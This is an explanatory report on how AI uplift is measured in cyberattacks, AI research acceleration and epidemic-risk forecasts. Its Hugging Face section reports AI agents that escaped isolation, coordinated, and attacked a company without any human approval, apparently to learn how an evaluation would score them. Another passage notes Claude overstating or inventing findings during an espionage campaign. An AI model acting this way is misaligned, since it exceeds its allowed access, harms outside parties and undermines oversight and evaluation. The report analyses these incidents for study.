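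Novices' rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute with AI, an uplift ratio of about 2 when calculated from the unrounded rates. This matched the experts' rate, which did not change significantly with AI. Elsewhere the paper gives the novices' unaided rate as 0.06, which would lower the ratio to about 1.2. The 0.06 is probably their average rate across work with and without AI, since it is about midway between 0.04 and 0.07.

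*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on the same two programs in October 2026. Each model worked alone and attempted each program five times. The table shows scores out of seven.

| Who analysed the programs | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Ten weakest people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
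| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Doria and colleagues could rule out that GPT-5.5 Pro, Opus 4.8 or Kimi K3 scored more than one point below the best people on either program. For each of the other six models, they could not rule this out on at least one program. GPT-5.5 Pro, Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 took about 11 minutes per program, while the best people averaged 75 minutes on the first and 47 on the second.

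The human scores appear to mix work done with and without AI, because everyone in the original trial had AI for one program, so they can't cleanly measure either. No one has tested people using the 2026 models on these programs, so it is unknown whether an expert's help would still improve the results of a model that already scores above six.

Gemma 4, a weaker model, scored 3.2 on the first program when it had to look up each piece of code with a tool, and 6.8 when all the code was in its prompt. A test of AI alone can therefore miss a model's ability if the tester, like a novice, has not found the right way to use it.

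### Who gains more from AI

Aguirre et al. and Basque et al. both found signs that less skilled people gain more from AI, but results from a contest run by the training company Hack The Box suggest the opposite. According to SecurityBrief UK, the contest had 120 teams with AI agents and 958 without. AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams, while less skilled teams had weaker results. Teams apparently chose whether to use AI, so the elite teams that used it may already have been stronger.

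Differences in the tools may explain part of the conflict. Basque and colleagues built ready-made AI functions into the analysis software, so a novice only had to click on one. A team that directs an agent has to decide what to ask it and notice when it has gone wrong. For an attacker with an agent, skill with AI may matter as much as skill in hacking. In Tang and colleagues' contest, 91% of people with little hacking knowledge but much experience of using AI solved more than one challenge, while 85% of those with little hacking knowledge and little AI experience solved at most one.

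Professionals can still help agents outside contests by recognising false findings, which saves the time an agent would waste on them. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had agents and ten professionals look for weaknesses in a live university network of about 8,000 machines. Some versions of their agent cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but the agents reported more weaknesses that did not exist than the professionals did.

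Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) quotes Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security company XBOW, as saying the models work best with a person whose skill matches theirs. Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks said attackers would learn to use the models faster than defenders because attackers already know how attacks work. Both companies sell security products, but their view fits Lin and colleagues' results and gives a reason to expect skilled attackers to benefit first.

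### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about thirty organisations, and had broken into a small number of them. It attributed 80–90% of the operations to the AI, a figure that *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* repeats. Anthropic said people had to make perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign.

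Outside security researchers disputed the account. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that defenders normally share after an attack, so nobody else could check it. Some critics also doubted that so much of the work was autonomous, or that such automation was new, since hackers have long automated much of what they do with ordinary software. Anthropic said that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the hackers had to check its work.

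The percentage is also hard to interpret. Anthropic could observe only what passed through Claude, so it may have missed human work done elsewhere. The share of work done by the AI also doesn't measure how much the outcome depended on it. In an operation of a thousand actions where people make five decisions, the AI does more than 99% of the work by count, but the operation might fail if any one of those decisions were missing.

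By Anthropic's account, the campaign was the work of a skilled team using AI. People chose the targets and kept control of the most important decisions, but the AI worked alone for long stretches in between. California's clause on cyberattacks would probably not cover the campaign, because it requires an absence of meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's phrase "without human intervention" would probably not cover it either, but its looser paraphrase, "without a person guiding each step", might.

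To find out how much the people mattered, a researcher would have to run a similar operation in a simulation with experts making the decisions, then with novices, then with no people. No one has published such an experiment. If all three versions succeeded equally often, the people's decisions made no difference to the success rate. If only the version with experts succeeded, testing the AI alone would have missed the danger.

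The uplift ratio can't be calculated from the campaign either, because nobody knows what the same hackers would have achieved without Claude. If the 80–90% did describe working time, and people still had to do the remaining 10–20% of each operation, the same staff could have handled five to ten times as many targets. That would be a large gain even if the AI had no skills that the hackers lacked.

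### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cyber evaluation. No person intended the attack. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the evaluation would score them.

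People had built the agents, given them computing power and set them a hacking task, but nobody chose this target or approved the attack. It lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In the espionage campaign, by contrast, people chose the targets and could have called off the operation at each decision.

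The AI had no attacker to help, so a threshold that measures only uplift would not cover the incident. Safeguards against misuse, such as refusing requests or banning an account, would have had no malicious user to stop. The relevant safeguards limit what agents can reach and alert somebody when agents exceed those limits.

The incident is better evidence about real targets than AISI's simulations, since Hugging Face was a working company with its own defences. But it is weak evidence of how often such attacks would succeed, because it would not have become known if it had failed. It also involved hundreds of agents working together. A test that runs one agent at a time and averages the results could put a model below a threshold that a large group of copies would cross.

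## AI research: faster researchers or automated research

An AI company can measure what AI adds to its research by how much faster its researchers work with AI, or by how much of the research AI completes without them. Companies cite both as signs of progress towards automated research, but a company can do well on one and badly on the other.

### One slow step

Suppose two laboratories each have a research project that would take 100 hours without AI, split into five tasks that researchers do one after another. In the first laboratory, AI halves the time people need for each task but can't finish any task alone. In the second, AI does four of the tasks alone in almost no time. People still do the fifth, which takes 25 hours longer because they also have to check the AI's work.

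| Task (hours) | Without AI | AI speeds up every task | AI does four tasks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Running experiments | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Analysing data | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Writing up | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Judging results and choosing the next step | 60 | 30 | 85 |
| **Total** | **100** | **50** | **85** |
| **Pace** | **1** | **2** | **1.18** |

The first laboratory doubles its pace without automating anything. The second automates 80% of its tasks and speeds up by only 18%. Even if checking took no time, its pace could never exceed 100/60, or 1.67, however good the AI became at the other four tasks. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, then

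pace = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

and the pace can never exceed 1/(1 − p). Anthropic has run into the same limit, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Claude produces so much code that human review has become the constraint.

A laboratory can avoid the limit by reviewing less, at the risk of missing errors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects and found that people other than the author reviewed about 80% of code changes that showed no signs of AI. The review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did show signs of AI. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific users may account for it.

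### Developers with and without AI

In the best-known trial of people working with AI, METR had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed afterwards that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

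The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is weak evidence about current models. It is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own uplift.

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), an uplift ratio of 1/0.82, or about 1.2. New recruits took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

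METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Leaving out such tasks removes the cases where uplift is largest.

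Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken. Some chose different tasks because they had AI, so time saved on a fixed task no longer measured how much AI had helped them. In a later survey, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about the speed and the value of people's work.

Field data avoid some of these problems because nobody has to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. It followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to the company's code.

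Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. Some of that growth may have had causes other than AI, so He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave multipliers of about 1.14 and 1.18, neither clearly distinguishable from no effect, though these methods understate a gain that grows with practice.

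By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. If writing code had been the developers' whole job, and AI had done 90% of it unaided, Amdahl's law would have allowed a tenfold gain. But people still had to direct the AI and check its code. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company responded mostly by automating review, and the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

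The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But a count of pull requests doesn't measure how useful the extra code was. The company also sells customer-support software, and AI research depends on experiments, which need computing power as well as code.

### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure of AI alone is the 50% time horizon, which resembles the one AISI uses for cyber tasks. The model works without human help on tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also been timed on. METR fits a curve to the results to show how the model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

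In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at a 50% success rate to be 4 hours and 49 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was only 27 minutes. METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, which raised the 50% estimate to 5 hours and 20 minutes. In March, a correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%.

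In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. A stronger model might therefore score no higher.

A horizon also can't be converted directly into uplift. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a researcher five hours. The researcher lets the model try first, spends an hour checking the result, and does the task by hand if the model has failed. The expected time is

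1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 hours,

an uplift ratio of about 1.4. If checking takes three hours, the expected time is 5.5 hours and the model slows the researcher down. The model's horizon is the same in both cases.

### Claude as leader and OpenAI's research intern

Companies' figures often mix work done by AI alone with work done by people using AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic wrote that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, so the figure doesn't measure AI acting alone. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work.

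The 26% doesn't measure speed either. If it were a share of researchers' time, and Claude's part needed no supervision, handing over that work would multiply the pace of research by at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35. Supervision would reduce that gain, and faster work on the other 74% would add to it, but the 26% doesn't include any such speedup.

That same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to need four to eight hours of human work, so most of these successes came from human-AI teams. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's next goal is to build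 an automated researcher by March 2028 that would set its own research questions and need less supervision.

In November, the company reported how often its agents succeed on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives the following estimates.

| Research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

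Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). For example, if researchers split their requests equally between those two types of work, agents would succeed 52% of the time, but with the same model that rate would rise to 65.5% if three quarters of requests were for monitoring.

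By October, each researcher also ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. The capabilities of OpenAI's models grew much less. On the company's version of an index that combines many test scores, they had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI, the research organisation that created the index, estimates 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. The two figures cover different periods and sets of models, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of acceleration. Still, they give no sign that progress has sped up nearly as much as the use of agents.

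On uplift, Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model. That is close to the comparison in OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement. The result suggests that the company may be near or past that threshold, even though its agents fail at most longer tasks when working alone. But the researchers were stating a preference, and METR's first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them.

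### Has Anthropic's pace doubled?

One of the two ways to cross Anthropic's AI research threshold depends on the pace of progress, whoever does the work. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Evidence that AI can't replace a researcher doesn't rule out this kind of acceleration.

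80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that by August 2026, Anthropic had stated in a new risk report that its models had not sped up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and had invited METR to check. Anthropic's estimates then rose. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times.

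METR published its findings on 5 November, after 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate was about 2, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

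METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the increase above the old pace, AI's contribution alone would have raised the pace to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

times its former level, short of a doubling. The uncertainty is wide enough to include a doubling due to AI alone.

Staff told METR that AI drives research mainly by assisting people rather than by working entirely on its own, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The near-doubling therefore came mostly from people working with AI, and a test of AI alone could have missed it.

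Outsiders can't fully check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the public estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

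Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic's threshold "has already been crossed". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) adds that Anthropic had just told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his promise that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

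Cotra may be right, but the public evidence doesn't establish it. The threshold requires twice the fastest pace Anthropic had sustained before AI contributed much. METR used growth from 2023 to 2025 for comparison, and cautioned that this growth may have been unusually slow. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement on ordinary research.

### How much faster each researcher would have to be

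Cotra also argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, because AI speeds up the development of better methods, but effective compute also depends on computing power.

Anthropic's older figure of about 35-fold growth a year combined 4.2-fold from computing power with 8.4-fold from better methods. To double overall progress without buying computing power any faster, methods would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast, because

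(2 × ln 35.3 − ln 4.2) / ln 8.4 ≈ 2.7.

This falls within Cotra's own estimate of 2.5 to 3. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up, or about sevenfold here. Cotra raises her final estimate to roughly tenfold because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

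Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This matches Cotra's figure but only weakly supports it, since METR regards the polls as very weak evidence and Cotra acknowledges that the true number could be much higher or lower. The estimate of 1.46 from He et al. is far below both figures, though it comes from ordinary software work with older models.

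### Forecasts of an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, distinguishes coding uplift from what it calls an Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder milestone as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

In the notation used earlier, coding uplift is HAI/H, while the Automated Coder arrives when AI exceeds H. Suppose engineers produce 100 units of work without AI, AI produces 60 without them, and together they produce 300. Uplift is threefold, but the Automated Coder hasn't arrived, because a company that had to choose between its engineers and AI would keep the engineers. Even an Automated Coder doesn't automate all of AI research, because people may still choose the experiments and judge the results.

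The project's median estimate of AI's coding uplift at the start of 2026 was 1.6, meaning that AI was worth as much as having 1.6 times as many software engineers. That spring, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By these estimates, a company with a threshold at a coding uplift of 1.5 would already have crossed it, more than two years before reaching a threshold based on the Automated Coder.

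The date also depends on which evidence the forecast uses. The project's original model used METR's time horizon to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises this approach because the date can move from 2028 to 2049 depending on whether each doubling of the horizon is assumed to be easier than the last. It argues that even rough estimates of uplift would narrow the range.

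The AI Futures Project later revised its model to use uplift and revenue. The forecast dates moved only slightly earlier, though the group felt somewhat more confident in them. Uplift is a sensible basis for forecasts because it measures help that researchers already get. But METR couldn't determine uplift for even 57 developers in its follow-up trial, and forecasters who start from uplift must still assume how much of it would remain if AI worked without the engineers.

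## Forecasts of epidemic risk if AI matches expert virologists

Forecasters have also used tests of AI alone to predict what people might do with AI. The largest attempt in biology is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

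The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that AI had matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers why experiments go wrong. The 1.5% is a conditional forecast, a probability that assumes another stated event has happened. The assumed event concerns AI alone, but the epidemic requires people to act, whether deliberately or carelessly.

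### The participants and the questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* includes forecasts from 46 experts, of whom 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology and 78% had a doctorate. The institute approached about 1,500 experts and told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work, and only about 3% finished. People who accept such a task may worry more about biological attacks than those who decline. But the generalists, invited because they had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, gave similar answers, so the experts' interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole result.

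Participants answered in the months before April 2025. They estimated the risk for 2028 without any assumption about AI, and then under thirteen assumptions about what AI would be able to do in early 2026. Some assumptions concerned AI alone, such as its performance on the virology test or on a set of long written questions about biological threats. Others concerned people using AI, for example that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus.

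Dividing 1.5% by 0.3% gives a fivefold increase, but this doesn't mean that the typical expert expected one. Three invented experts show why.

| | No assumption | If AI matches the virologists | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.05% | 1.5% | 30-fold |
| Expert B | 0.3% | 0.3% | None |
| Expert C | 2% | 4% | 2-fold |
| **Median** | **0.3%** | **1.5%** | **2-fold** |

The median risks are the same as in the study, but the median increase is twofold and nobody expects the risk to rise fivefold.

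The institute's chart shows a confidence interval around each median, which indicates how precisely the median was estimated from 46 people's answers, not how much those people disagreed. A later survey by the same institute gives a better idea of the disagreement. Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters a very similar question and again found a median of 0.3%, but a quarter of them answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

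Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Around the end of 2025, the crowd forecast in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 7% chance of a major biological event caused by human bioengineering before 2030. Over four years, that is about 1.8% a year, or six times the experts' 0.3%. But RAND's question also counts epidemics among animals and plants, so both forecasts could be reasonable.

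### From a test score to an epidemic

A model that scores well on the virology test can't cause an epidemic unless, among other things, someone willing to do harm has access to it and the model answers their questions. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that only a few hundred virologists from top programmes have this level of skill today, while hundreds of millions of people could have it through language models. It concludes that the chance of an intentional release would then grow by orders of magnitude.

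If risk were proportional to the number of people with access, it would grow about a millionfold. The experts' median forecasts differ only fivefold, so the experts must have thought that other obstacles would stop nearly everyone.

Elicitation is one of those obstacles. Most people ask chatbots what they would have searched for on Google three years ago, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Even novices trying hard to score well on biology questions often did worse with the models than the models did alone.

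Someone also has to do the laboratory work, and in the Active Site trial, AI did not clearly raise the share of novices who completed it. Robots can't yet replace those novices. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* found in the winter of 2025–26 that few laboratories have robots and that even advanced laboratories typically need a person to help with the physical steps.

A workshop report from CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, concluded that the near absence of biological attacks has "no good explanation", since the technical barriers seem low. Better advice from AI would add little risk if attacks are rare because few people are willing to carry them out, but AI could add much more if the barriers are higher than they seem and it lowers them.

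Parry and colleagues count accidental laboratory leaks as human-caused outbreaks, so AI could also raise the risk they forecast by drawing more inexperienced people into work with viruses. Because the forecast combines accidents with deliberate attacks, it can't show how much of the increase comes from each.

Righetti, who co-wrote the 2025 survey, instead based his own estimate of the added risk from lone attackers on tests of people using AI. He also named a barrier that troubleshooting questions don't measure: finding out which viruses could cause an epidemic. When he assumed AI lowered this barrier too, expected deaths rose from 14,000 to 50,000 a year.

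### The effect of safeguards

The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. They considered a world in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, for which the median risk was 1.25%. They then assumed two further measures:

- Frontier models would have to be closed, so that nobody could download and modify them, and developers would protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals.
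- Major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

With both in place, the median fell to 0.4%. That removes

(1.25 − 0.4) / (1.25 − 0.3) ≈ 89%

of the increase. But screening would also hinder people who don't use AI, so it would lower the risk even if AI had not advanced. The fairest comparison for the 0.4% is therefore the risk with screening and without the AI advance, which is probably below 0.3%. AI may still add more risk behind these safeguards than the 0.1-point difference suggests.

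The 0.4% forecast also applies only if all the measures are in force. In the AI Security Institute's comparison of cyber capabilities, open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. As long as developers can publish such models, the first measure is not in force, and a developer that protects only its own closed model can't claim the full reduction.

### What else would be true if the condition held

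Most participants expected AI to reach the abilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. To forecast the risk of an epidemic if AI matched the top team of virologists by early 2026, they had to imagine much faster progress. Such progress would probably also bring AI that gives better help in the laboratory, plans better and has more users. These changes would raise the risk even if skill at answering virology questions added nothing.

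The effect can be large enough to produce the study's figures by itself. Suppose an expert thinks AI progress will be either fast or slow, with these invented probabilities:

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this pace | 10% | 90% |
| Chance that AI matches the virologists by early 2026 | 80% | 2% |
| Risk of an epidemic in 2028 | 1.8% | 0.13% |

At either pace, the risk is the same whether or not AI matches the virologists. The expert's unconditional forecast is

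0.1 × 1.8% + 0.9 × 0.13% ≈ 0.3%.

The chance of a match is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 9.8%. Fast progress accounts for 8 of those 9.8 points, or 82%, so the forecast if AI matches the virologists is

0.82 × 1.8% + 0.18 × 0.13% ≈ 1.5%.

This expert's two forecasts equal the study's medians, even though the expert believes that AI's skill in virology adds no risk. The expert forecasts a higher risk if AI matches expert virologists only because that would be a sign of fast progress.

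After the survey, the institute worked with SecureBio to compare o3 with teams of virologists. By April 2025, the model had matched the best of five teams. The invented expert could take this as proof of fast progress and adopt 1.5%. But the expert might instead conclude that the test was easier for AI than it had seemed. If AI had a 50% chance of matching the virologists even under slow progress, the chance of a match would be 53%, and fast progress would account for only 15% of it. The forecast would then be

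0.15 × 1.8% + 0.85 × 0.13% ≈ 0.38%.

The same result therefore justifies a forecast of 1.5% if AI advanced faster than the expert expected, or 0.38% if the expert had misjudged the test. The survey recorded forecasts only for the first case. SecureBio was surprised by how well models identified the virologists' consensus answers, which gives some support to the explanation that experts misjudged the test.

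The 0.3% forecast already includes some chance that AI will match the virologists, so it is also not the risk in a world without capable AI. An expert who answers 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matches the virologists can't consistently give a match more than a 20% chance, because a higher chance would by itself push the overall forecast above 0.3%. In the example, the risk if AI fails to match the virologists is about 0.17%. The risk with a match is therefore about nine times the risk without one, even though the two published figures differ fivefold.

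The 1.5% is a forecast for 2028, so it depends on how many people will use capable models by then and what safeguards those models will have. Anthropic has tightened the safeguards on its models since the survey, so an expert who had assumed weaker ones would now have a reason to lower the figure.

### The case for taking the 1.5% seriously

AI met the condition almost a year before the date in the question, which leaves more time for people to learn to use the ability before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute thought AI had probably also met the condition on long written questions about biological threats. The best newer models have since scored well above o3 on the virology test. For an expert who took o3's result as a sign of fast progress, these scores are further evidence of it.

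The experts got the dates wrong because they misjudged how fast AI would improve, which few of them study. This doesn't refute their judgement about risk, since how better virology advice might lead to an epidemic is a question much closer to their own field.

And the stakes are high enough that a discounted figure still matters. An increase of 1.2 percentage points in the yearly risk of an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths means at least

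0.012 × 100,000 = 1,200

more expected deaths a year. If three quarters of the increase came from mistaken assumptions, at least 300 would remain. Righetti's estimate of the added risk from lone attackers is of the same order, although he worked on both and so can't count as an independent check.

On balance, the 1.5% forecast is a good reason to test how much novices and experts can do with these models in a laboratory, though it is a poor estimate of the present risk.

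### Forecasts before and after the Active Site trial

Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would complete all three core tasks. This gave the institute a chance to see how such evidence changes people's minds.

| | Internet only | With AI | Uplift ratio |
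|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters, median | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% | 2.00 |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.79** |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the actual success rates, but they came closest to predicting the ratio between the rates with and without AI. The virologists mostly underestimated how hard the work is for beginners, with or without AI, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how much they had to learn. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, so they could be due to chance.

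The forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave a median of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again. By then they knew the trial's result and had seen one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and among the 15 most accurate it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The range of answers also narrowed, but this may be partly because people moved towards the rest of the group.

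The result led forecasters to cut their estimates of novices' ability to complete the whole process of making a virus by considerably more than their estimates of outbreak risk. This makes sense if they thought laboratory skill was only one of several obstacles to causing an outbreak.

Parry and colleagues also asked about hypothetical repeats of the trial with 2026 models. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold uplift, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk was 0.7%. If half succeeded, it was 1.3%. The forecasters thought such results unlikely soon. Even for a repeat in 2030, their median forecast was that 11% would succeed with AI, and three quarters expected 15% or less. The 0.7% is therefore hard to interpret for the same reason as the 1.5%: forecasters who saw a 25% success rate in 2026 would also conclude that AI was improving much faster than they had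 thought.

### How strongly each kind of evidence moved forecasters

The next table sets the two surveys side by side.

| Evidence | Unit | Assumed or actual | Median risk for 2028 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches a top team on the virology test | AI alone | Assumed | 0.3% → 1.5% | × 5 |
| Half of novices succeed in a repeat of the trial | Novices with AI | Assumed | 0.3% → 1.3% | × 4.3 |
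| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | Novices with AI | Assumed | 0.3% → 1.25% | × 4.2 |
| A repeat of the trial finds fivefold uplift | Novices with AI | Assumed | 0.3% → 0.7% | × 2.3 |
| Active Site trial finds no clear uplift | Novices with AI | Actual | 0.3% → 0.2% | × 0.67 |

The 2025 experts' forecasts of epidemic risk changed most for the case where AI matches expert virologists, although this test is the furthest from an epidemic. A model can match the virologists while every novice still fails in the laboratory. If half of non-experts could synthesise influenza, the hands-on obstacle would be largely gone. If the experts had considered only what each ability would cause, they should have given the influenza case a much higher risk, but they gave it a slightly lower one.

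The small difference between 1.25% and 1.5% could easily be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for why the two forecasts are so close. The experts may have treated both abilities mainly as signs of how advanced AI had become. Or people may be unable to reliably distinguish between such small probabilities, and may write roughly 1% when something sounds alarming.

The 2025 experts also answered before the Active Site trial. Parry and colleagues' forecasters had initially expected too much of AI, predicting that it would more than double novices' success in the laboratory. If the 2025 experts also overestimated how easily good advice turns into laboratory work, that is a reason to revise their 1.5% estimate downwards. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much the models of 2028 will help.

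The small response to the actual result was reasonable for similar reasons. The trial's interval was wide enough to include a doubling of novices' success, so forecasters had little reason to rule out a useful effect. When a question states that half of novices succeed, forecasters don't have to allow for a small sample or outdated models, so assumed results will tend to move forecasts further than real ones.

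### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute has not published a second survey of its 2025 experts, and its newest forecasts come from AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard in September that reports the median forecast of four leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The models search the web, read sources and update their forecasts every week, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Biological risk is one of the subjects they forecast.

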